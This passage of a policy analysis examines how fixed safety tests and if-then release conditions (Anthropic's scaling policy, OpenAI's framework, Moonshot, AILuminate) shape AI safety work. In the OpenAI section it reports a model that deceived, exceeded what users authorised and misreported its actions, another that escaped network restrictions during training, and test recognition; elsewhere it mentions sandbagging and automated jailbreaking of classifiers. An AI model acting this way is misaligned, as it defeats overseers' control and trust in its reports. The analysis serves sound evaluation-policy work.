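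Moonshot changed course in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the removal, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The new model still outperformed its predecessor, so the removal slowed the growth of a dangerous ability without reversing it.

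Removing the material from training looks more like durable work than adding a filter would. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters on the company's website. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that the company removed the material from the later stages of text training and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning. Moonshot could repeat the method for its next model.

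It is unclear what prompted the removal. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would push hacking ability beyond what already existed. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI. But Moonshot had to choose its training data well before then, so the proposal can have prompted the removal only if the company knew of it in advance. The British and American findings came three months before the announcement, so their timing fits better, although nobody has shown a link. Governments and security researchers were also growing more afraid of AI-driven attacks, which gave a company that wants foreign customers reason to respond.

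The standard has no pass mark for hacking ability, so it did not require the removal, but it may have made the work easier. Chinese developers already had to screen their training data with keywords, classifiers and human checks, so Moonshot probably had tools and staff that it could apply to a new category. In the worked model this would be a case of negative k, where work done for the test makes durable work easier. This is a guess about one company, and it would not explain why the same tools had not been used on K3.

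Chinese officials seem dissatisfied with the existing tests. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry, which had helped draft the 2025 standard, began recruiting companies to build a new benchmark because it thought current frameworks fell short. According to the South China Morning Post, the benchmark will add stress tests and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and will again cover 31 risks in five categories. If the risks are the same 31, a filter tuned to familiar wording will be less likely to pass, but a developer will still get no credit for removing hacking material from its training data.

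## What happened when AI companies set their own release conditions

Chinese developers have to meet pass marks set by the state, while American developers have mostly written their own release conditions. The most influential kind is the if-then commitment, which requires a developer to have stated safeguards in place before releasing a model that crosses a capability threshold. For example, if a model could help a science graduate make a biological weapon, the developer cannot release it without filters that block such requests.

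Few if-then commitments name a test and a score, so few are strictly fixed-benchmark requirements. But they create the same temptation to put the work needed to meet the condition ahead of other safety work. Anthropic's case is especially useful because people who ran its policy have described how it affected the company's priorities.

### Anthropic's conditions from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 to models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains that it specified these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what safeguards much stronger models would need.

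Anthropic's scaling policy originally required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its safeguards, according to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version also allowed this when a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

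The first version of Anthropic's policy came closest to a fixed benchmark, since it specified some tests in advance and set a strict timetable for running them. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the set tests and required staff to argue that a model was well short of each threshold, because set tests might miss new dangers or trigger a warning too early. It also extended the longest gap allowed between full assessments from three months to six. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter gap had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more thorough testing and better methods.

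Anthropic came close to admitting displacement when it explained why it had loosened its own rule. Having to test on schedule took effort away from improving the tests, which would have helped with every later model. Anthropic did not publish how many hours were involved, and the admission also served its interests because it helped explain the change.

The company's review of its first year supports the claim a little. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late because staff were improving them. Some other tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a model can look less capable than it is and so stay under a threshold. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

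### What the conditions made Anthropic do

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They included classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. The company says its Responsible Scaling Policy led it to develop them.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of it. But he attributes much of the benefit to coordination. Teams with other priorities had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, decide which customers could have exemptions, and get partners that sold the models to run the same checks. A public goal backed by leadership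 made it easier to get all these teams to cooperate.

In a large company, a requirement may lead to lasting work that everybody already wanted but nobody had the authority to organise. The economic models of displacement leave out this benefit because they treat a developer as a single decision-maker.

Building a safeguard does not ensure that it keeps working. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's report disclosed a gap in its classifiers that the company had not noticed for eleven months.

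The effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky says the conditions led Anthropic to build its security capacity faster and to focus on protecting its model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Much of the work went into limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the large files. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it led the company to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

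If Karnofsky is right, the condition increased total spending on security while displacing some of the broader work. A regulator who looked only at the security budget would have missed the displacement. He raises this as a worry and gives no figures, although Anthropic later moved staff to this kind of broad improvement.

### Why Anthropic dropped the hard conditions

In version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell short. Its main public reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers went ahead, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer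 reports.

That argument is about the downsides of pausing, and it would apply even if the thresholds measured danger perfectly. Karnofsky's other arguments are about how the conditions distorted safety work.

One problem was that the later conditions were out of reach. The next levels implied protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting weights as "currently not possible". Karnofsky says the urgency of the ASL-3 effort disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He concludes that a condition works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

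Karnofsky also argued that the policy rewarded the company for deciding that a model had not crossed a threshold. In an invented example, experts think a model is equally likely to be just over a threshold or just under it. If the company declares it over, it must pause at a cost of $2 billion, whereas declaring it under and adding some precautions costs $50 million. The second answer can then look more persuasive even if everyone is honest. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to reach such conclusions, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

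Anthropic's own examples show how much room there was for judgment. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk. But passing those tests did not prove that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, the company had more powerful models.

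Another threshold concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that this decision took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. It still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage. Anthropic says it has generally added the relevant safeguards in borderline cases. If so, the pressure Karnofsky describes may have affected the company's public statements more than its precautions.

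### The case that Anthropic left when the conditions began to bind

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing it in advance, but argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that dropping them makes it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. Another critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

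The timing supports the critics' case, because Anthropic twice loosened a condition when it was about to become burdensome. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 came into force, the company narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Version 3 then removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after Anthropic said how hard it was to rule out that a model had reached it. The new threshold is an AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously used this definition for the next level up.

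Anthropic has an answer to each point. It said theft by insiders mattered less for the weapons risk than jailbreaks, which could give many people access to an unguarded model. Karnofsky had been pressing for a new policy since February 2025, a year before the Opus 4.6 decision. The company also kept the ASL-3 safeguards, though they were costly to run. A badly designed condition may do no visible harm until it starts to constrain the company, so the timing is consistent with both accounts.

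Karnofsky works for Anthropic and designed the replacement, so he had reasons to describe the old policy as harmful. But he also says the old policy led the company to do things it otherwise would not have done, which weakens the case for replacing it. His testimony is good evidence that the conditions changed what people worked on, but weaker evidence that the harm outweighed the benefit, since he measures neither.

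Williams and Freund first viewed version 3 negatively but came to see it more positively. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their conditions without publishing more about their risks in return.

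### The goals that replaced them

Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, most with target dates, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must still delay if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable AI and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its serious competitors can make such a case and it cannot. On thezvi's reading, this leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releases.

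The roadmap gives outsiders their first dated record of the safety goals that Anthropic met, postponed or dropped. The table lists six goals that had come due or closed by October 2026, taken from the roadmap's log and Anthropic's *Previous goals*. Anthropic closed a seventh, a roadmap for policymakers, in July, when it decided that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal. Claude's constitution describes how the company wants its models to behave.

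| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how data retention affects safety | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Plan an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly" achieved without the physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
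| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved; retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers can | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |

Most of this work is durable. For the last goal, Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with people competing for cash rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the people had taken weeks or months, and Anthropic can reuse it on later classifiers. But Anthropic chose the comparison, ran it and judged the result. It then removed the goal, so it has no public target for keeping the system ahead as attackers improve.

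In May, flexible goals allowed Anthropic to postpone its plan for the secure environment so that it could move staff to a long list of ordinary security improvements. Karnofsky feared that the old conditions had crowded out this work. A hard condition would have given the company more reason to finish the required project first.

Flexibility also made it easier to fall short. Anthropic admits that it tested its arguments about its models' alignment less extensively than it had intended when it set the goal on Claude's constitution. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing new. Stopping those checks may have been a good use of staff time, but the incomplete testing was clearly a shortfall. After the company retired the goal, the roadmap still had dated goals for security, misuse and policy, but none for alignment.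 Anthropic says it is reconsidering which alignment goals would be most useful.

None of this shows whether total safety work rose or fell after February. The most relevant figure comes from one week in July 2026, when about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. Without a comparable figure from before version 3, nobody can tell whether dropping the hard conditions changed the share. Williams and Freund suggest the company could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, which would at least limit how far that work could shrink.

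### Who decides when a model crosses a threshold

If the threat of a pause had discouraged Anthropic from admitting risks, the company should have become more candid once the threat was gone. Its August 2026 risk report gives some support for this. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its classifiers and rated the risk higher in two of the four areas it assessed, though neither rose above "low". It still maintained that its models had not reached the threshold for automated research.

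METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was less sure. It had already concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

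METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's best estimate is right at the threshold of two years of progress in one, but the range extends well to either side. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

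Anthropic had meanwhile changed the definition twice. In April it specified that the overall progress of AI capabilities must double, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. In July it added that the threshold would not apply if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Both changes ruled out interpretations under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner. They also brought the threshold closer to the danger it is meant to detect, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. A company that decides what to count still has a great deal of discretion, even when its threshold contains a number.

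This disagreement arose under a policy in which crossing the threshold no longer triggers a pause, so the uncertainty Anthropic complained about didn't come only from the old policy's incentives. Removing the pause may make a company more honest about its doubts without improving its measurements.

Outside review helps with this, although version 3 requires it only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. In April, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request a review. The trust had not requested one for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic invited METR to review it anyway. In October, it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). But the company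 removed most of METR's reasoning about the causes of the speed-up from the public version, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

### OpenAI's framework and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI calls its if-then policy the Preparedness Framework. A model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as hacking needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

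In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking this policy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for hacking. The group read the policy as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A more accurate test of hacking would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the condition meant. A developer that interprets its own conditions can choose the reading that lets it release the model.

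Seven months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond what users had authorised without asking them, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

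Failing disrupted OpenAI's plans. The company had intended the model for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and the announcement came a day before its annual developer conference. xAI had released models that missed its published targets, but after September OpenAI's staff had good reason to expect that failing would delay a launch.

The case is weaker evidence about what kind of work the condition encourages. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the reports don't identify the evaluations or give scores. Astra had improved in that it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its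 authorised limits. If the same training makes a model more persistent and more likely to exceed those limits, OpenAI could have raised the failed scores by making Astra less persistent, without lasting progress on deception.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company had less than two months, which is enough time for training aimed at the failed tests but not for a new research programme, though it may have been able to use research already under way. The successor also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes any improvement in its scores harder to interpret.

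The tests may not have been the only reason for the decision. On 20 September, another OpenAI model had got round its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. Earlier that summer, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. A company under that much scrutiny might hold back a borderline model it would have released with the same scores a year earlier.

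### Less time for testing

A test that must finish before release can delay the launch, so managers have a reason to shorten it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, when they had previously had months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

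Automation can save time without making tests worse, as Anthropic's system for finding jailbreaks did. Other methods are harder to speed up. Anthropic warned in its roadmap that examining a new model's inner workings might take longer than the time available before its first release. Its safety officer could also let staff use a new model internally before the alignment audit was complete, and the company expected this would usually happen. Outside review takes longer still. METR published its review of the August risk report about 12 weeks after the report came out, while Anthropic's policy asks required reviewers to comment within 30 days.

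Short deadlines favour tests that developers can run quickly, which are often fixed sets of questions. But companies would hurry their tests even without release conditions, because they want to launch before their competitors. The conditions may even protect some testing that would otherwise not happen. Anthropic's three-month timetable is better evidence that a requirement can make testing worse, because the company attributed its rushed work to the timetable.

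### A change of priorities with no pass mark

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, chose to shift its focus from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Someone looking for evidence that safety requirements displace research might count this as a loss of basic research and try to attribute it to a requirement.

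Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives other reasons in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods that translate its internal activity into text were making good progress. Anthropic was already using such tools in the monitors it runs on its models, although the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. No pass mark required the change, and six weeks earlier the company had retired its alignment goal with a target date, which included interpretability. The new work may also last, because a monitoring method that takes 18 months to develop could protect many later models.

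## Designing a test that rewards lasting work

Anthropic's old three-month timetable took staff away from improving the company's tests, so even a scheduling rule can affect lasting work. Whoever writes a requirement has to settle many such details, starting with how much to tell developers in advance.

### Announcing the topics or drawing them in secret

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams to policing roads. If the police have few cars and keep their positions secret, a driver in a hurry may speed everywhere. If the police announce which roads they will watch, drivers will at least slow down on those.

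Suppose a safety standard lists 100 risk topics, the regulator can test only 20, and a developer pays a penalty of 10 for each tested topic its model fails. If the regulator announces the 20 topics, any developer that can prepare a topic for less than 10 prepares those 20 and ignores the other 80. If the regulator draws the 20 at random and in secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of being tested, so leaving it unprepared costs 2 on average. A developer that can prepare a topic for 1 then prepares all 100. A developer that needs to spend 3 per topic prepares none, because it would pay 200 in penalties instead of 300 for preparation.

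Careful developers can usually prepare for a test more easily because they already have the staff and methods, while careless ones have to start from scratch. A secret test therefore gets more work out of careful developers but may get none out of careless ones. For people who find it hard to prepare, Lazear recommends announcing exactly what the test requires. A regulator that faces both kinds of developer could announce ten topics and draw the other ten in secret from the remaining 90.

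| Test | Topics prepared at a cost of 1 each | Topics prepared at a cost of 3 each |
|---|---|---|
| Announce 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Draw 20 in secret | 100 | 0 |
| Announce 10, draw 10 in secret | 100 | 10 |

The mixture only just works, because leaving one of the 90 topics unprepared costs 1.1 on average.

These figures assume that developers prepare topics one at a time. A durable alternative would be a training method that costs 80 and covers all 100 topics at once. If the regulator announces 20 topics, neither developer would use this method, because preparing those topics separately costs only 20 or 60. If the regulator draws 20 topics in secret, both would use it, because the careful developer would otherwise spend 100 on preparation and the careless one would pay 200 in penalties. Secrecy can therefore encourage durable work even at a careless firm, if a general method exists and isn't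 too expensive.

The size of the penalty matters too. Without the general method, the careless developer gives up on the secret test because the penalty for failing is too small to justify preparing. If the penalty were 16 per failed topic, the average penalty for an unprepared topic would be 3.2, and the developer would prepare for every topic. Blocking a release is a much heavier penalty for most companies, provided they believe it will happen.

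The regulator can still publish all 100 topics, so that everyone knows what the rule covers, and keep secret only the questions and which topics are drawn. In *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, Neal (2011) recommends varying both the format and the content of tests that carry rewards, to discourage coaching. He also recommends a separate test with nothing at stake, like the charity's own exam in the Kenyan trial, because teachers have no reason to distort its results.

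### Renewing the questions

A developer learns something from every secret test its models take, so the tests become less secret over time. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a repeated game between an evaluator and a developer. Each knows about only some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer may know about some that the evaluator doesn't.

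A published, fixed set of tasks provably cannot guarantee the best model for society if it leaves some tasks out, because the developer has no reason to work on the missing ones. If the evaluator instead draws one task in secret, the developer trains for everything it thinks might come up, which can include dangers the evaluator has never thought of. But this benefit depends on what the developer believes. If it is sure that the evaluator only asks about weapons, it still has no reason to work on anything else.

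A score based on one task depends mostly on luck. Drawing more tasks makes the score more reliable, but also shows the developer more of what the evaluator cares about. In the paper, the variance of the score is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tasks drawn. The upper limit on the harm from leaked information rises with m / (m + N), where m is the number of tasks the developer has seen so far and N is the number that exist.

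If an evaluator reveals 4 tasks per round from a universe of 400, it has revealed 40 after ten rounds, and the fraction is 40/440, or 9 per cent. Revealing 32 per round cuts the variance to an eighth but raises the fraction after ten rounds to 320/720, or 44 per cent.

The solution is to keep correcting the test. Incident reports and audits can reveal which dangers it neglects, and the evaluator then draws more tasks from those areas. This makes what the developer learned in earlier rounds less useful, so the evaluator can reveal more. In the paper's approximation, the best number of tasks per round grows with the square root of the speed of correction, so an evaluator that corrects gaps four times as fast can use about twice as many tasks. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind would not have this effect.

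Truong and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They used 48 models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, then built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that relied on four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the four of eight skills that those tasks didn't cover. When the evaluator drew its tasks in secret, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had plenty of sample tasks came close to the best result for society. Over 200 rounds, leaks made the developer's choices steadily worse if the evaluator never corrected its test. If it did correct the test, the losses rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and correcting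 slowly, which the paper describes as the default for many benchmarks.

The questions and answers were real, but the developer's behaviour was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how a company would respond. The model also leaves out the case that worries Lazear, in which a developer decides that preparing is too expensive. Its developer always tries to score as well as it can with a fixed capacity. The paper's recommendation of secrecy therefore suits a leading laboratory with a launch at stake better than a small firm that would rather pay a fine.

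### Who pays for new questions

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that the market will supply too few good questions. A question best distinguishes between models when it is close to the limit of what the strongest ones can do. As models improve, easy questions stop being informative, and replacing them requires rarer and more expensive experts.

The organisation that writes a benchmark also receives only part of its value, since regulators, buyers and rival developers all use the results. Suppose each new batch of questions is worth $4 million to society, and the first four batches cost $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $4 million. Society gains from the first three and breaks even on the fourth. A producer that collects a quarter of the value receives $1 million per batch, so it has no reason to produce more than one. Esposito and Zhang therefore want sustained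 public or quasi-public funding, with secret questions and open procedures.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't stop it from becoming too easy for the best models. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored between 95.8 and 100 per cent on all three versions of ARC Prize's ARC-AGI reasoning test in November 2026. The newest version barely distinguished between the top models, although many weaker ones still scored below 6 per cent on it.

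This is less of a problem for a safety floor than for a ranking. A floor only needs questions that separate models near the pass mark, and these may be much easier than the hardest available. Even if every current model passes, the floor can still catch a careless newcomer or a model that has got worse. But attacks on safeguards keep improving, so a test of jailbreak resistance needs expensive new material.

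A regulator would need staff to check and install new tests, as well as money to buy them. Truong and colleagues point out that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

### The case for stability

A stable test gives developers more reason to start long research programmes. It also makes progress easier to track than it was across xAI's versions of MASK.

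These are strong reasons to keep the topics, scoring rules and pass marks steady, but weaker reasons to keep the same questions. MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, favours a similar division, in which international standards would set broad guidelines and the detailed benchmarks under them would change quickly.

A regulator can keep scores comparable when the questions change by running several existing models on both the old and new sets. If they average 96 per cent on the old set and 92 on the new one, the new set is about four points harder. A later model that scores 93 on the new set has probably improved on the earlier average. Using several models reduces the effect of a chance result from any one of them.

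Sometimes a regulator has to change what it tests for, as IIHS did when it added a crash test for a danger that its original test missed. The regulator can announce these changes on a fixed schedule, and do the same for its pass marks to avoid the ratchet effect.

### Pass marks, grades and margins

Unlike a single pass mark, grades give developers a reason to keep improving, if buyers take them into account. But they turn one threshold into several, and a developer just above one may see no point in improving until the next is within reach. Finely divided grades can also suggest differences that hardly matter. Drivers of cars rated good in the American crash tests were barely safer than drivers of cars rated acceptable.

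For dangers where a bad product should stay off the market, it is reasonable to require a pass mark for release and publish the scores of models above it. Nobody can then sell a model that scores below the pass mark, and buyers have a reason to reward better models.

The pass mark needs a margin because each test is a sample. Suppose the regulator wants a true refusal rate of at least 95 per cent and accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a model exactly at that rate. If the questions are drawn independently, the model must refuse 292 of 300 (97.3 per cent), 962 of 1,000 (96.2 per cent), or about 95.4 per cent of 10,000.

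Margins penalise developers whose models are only slightly above the standard. On the 1,000-question test, a model with a true rate of 96 per cent would fail more often than it passed, while one at 97 per cent would pass about 94 per cent of the time. A bigger test reduces this problem but costs more.

### Retries and repeated answers

Unlimited retries would make the margin useless, just as they weaken China's pass marks. If the regulator allows two attempts, the second needs new questions, and requiring a score of 964 out of 1,000 each time can keep the total chance of a lucky pass below 5 per cent.

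The developer should have to report every attempt, including tests of versions it never released. Otherwise it could run twenty versions through a similar private test and submit whichever happened to do best. A developer that fails also needs some explanation, so it does not have to guess as the Hangzhou company did. The tester could name the topics and show a few example questions, then retire them.

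The rule must also state how to count several answers to the same question. Google's capability reports use more than one method. Google (2026) averaged five runs on a coding benchmark. For a physics benchmark, Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) gives "pass@8" results, which count a question as solved if any of eight answers is correct.

Pass@8, which counts a success in any of eight tries, would be a dangerous measure in a safety test. If a model refuses a request 90 per cent of the time, its average over eight tries will be about 90 per cent, and its pass@8 score will be close to perfect because it will almost certainly refuse at least once. But the chance that it refuses all eight times is only 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. Where one dangerous answer is enough to do harm, this chance is the relevant figure, because an attacker can keep asking.

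*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators give enough detail for others to understand and trust a result. For a pass mark, that detail should include the number of attempts and the method of counting.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A model may pass a test because its safeguards work or because it isn't capable enough to do much harm. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should therefore test models both with and without safeguards.

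The researchers illustrated this with four models that are now old. On multiple-choice questions about chemistry useful for weapons, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 per cent, against 45 per cent for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them, while o1 and Gemini complied with fewer than 15 per cent. A refusal test alone would have put o1 and Gemini in the same group, even though o1 had far more knowledge of the chemistry, so a failure of its safeguards or the theft of its weights would matter more. Without access to the raw models, the researchers had to estimate their knowledge from the finished products.

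A requirement can use the two results differently. The protected product has to reach the pass mark. The score without safeguards has no pass mark, but it determines how well the developer must protect the model's weights and how closely it must watch for misuse. The requirement would then take some account of security against theft. A developer might then try to make its model look weak when tested without safeguards, so an outside tester should run that test.

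Tests of the protected product also need harmless requests, to catch models that refuse too much. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its 1,010 dangerous prompts with a similar harmless one. Pairing makes it harder for a developer to pass with a filter that blocks every mention of a topic.

### Who runs the test

Developers can test their own models fastest, but they control the questions, the grading and the number of attempts. Private testers are more independent, although many depend on developers for income. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI laboratories and launched a public tracker of 17 safety benchmarks in December (Gray Swan, 2026). It says it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps control of the findings and publishes its conflict-of-interest policy. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with NVIDIA, which also makes AI models.

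Governments can also keep tests that developers have never seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with a US government centre. Scale's Max Fenkell argued that governments need their own tests because models learn to fit the widely available ones.

Until recently, an outside test required one side to trust the other. Either the developer handed over its model, or the tester sent secret questions to the developer's computers. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a method that avoids the need for this trust. The model answers the questions inside a sealed computing environment, and cryptographic checks confirm that neither side can see the other's material.

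OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two testers used the method on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies. This protects a test from leaking, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. A regulator would also have to confirm that the model in the sealed environment was the one on sale.

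### A working example: AILuminate

AILuminate, from MLCommons, combines hidden questions with grades. It tests chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Each language has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Developers cannot memorise the private prompts, but because both sets come from the same pool, they can specialise in the kinds of request the official test contains. Truong and colleagues identify this weakness in tests that change their questions but not their coverage.

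The five grades mostly compare a model with a reference system built from the two best-performing openly available small models. If the reference system gives unacceptable answers to 2 per cent of prompts, a model is graded "Good" with a rate between 1 and 3 per cent, "Very Good" below 1 per cent and "Poor" above 6 per cent. The middle grades therefore get harder to earn as small models improve. "Excellent" requires a rate of about 0.1 per cent or less, regardless of the reference system's rate. A large developer's own good results do not raise its next target, which weakens the ratchet.

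MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists bare models separately from systems with filters, so buyers can see which version earned a grade. It also warns that a good grade does not mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness. Taking part is voluntary, and providers can keep their systems out of the results, which a legal requirement could not allow. The French results leave out one system each from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted.

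AILuminate is still limited. Its main version covers single exchanges with a chatbot, and MLCommons publishes results in English and French. The English results include models as old as GPT-4o, which MLCommons graded "Good". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. The separate jailbreak benchmark is a draft that doesn't name the models, and work on agents is under way, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

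In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme to make the benchmark more like a certification. It plans a testing service with practice and official tests, and a risk label that non-specialists can use when buying AI. Google and Microsoft are among the backers, so companies that sell models are helping to build the label that will be used to rate them.

### Rewriting a weak requirement

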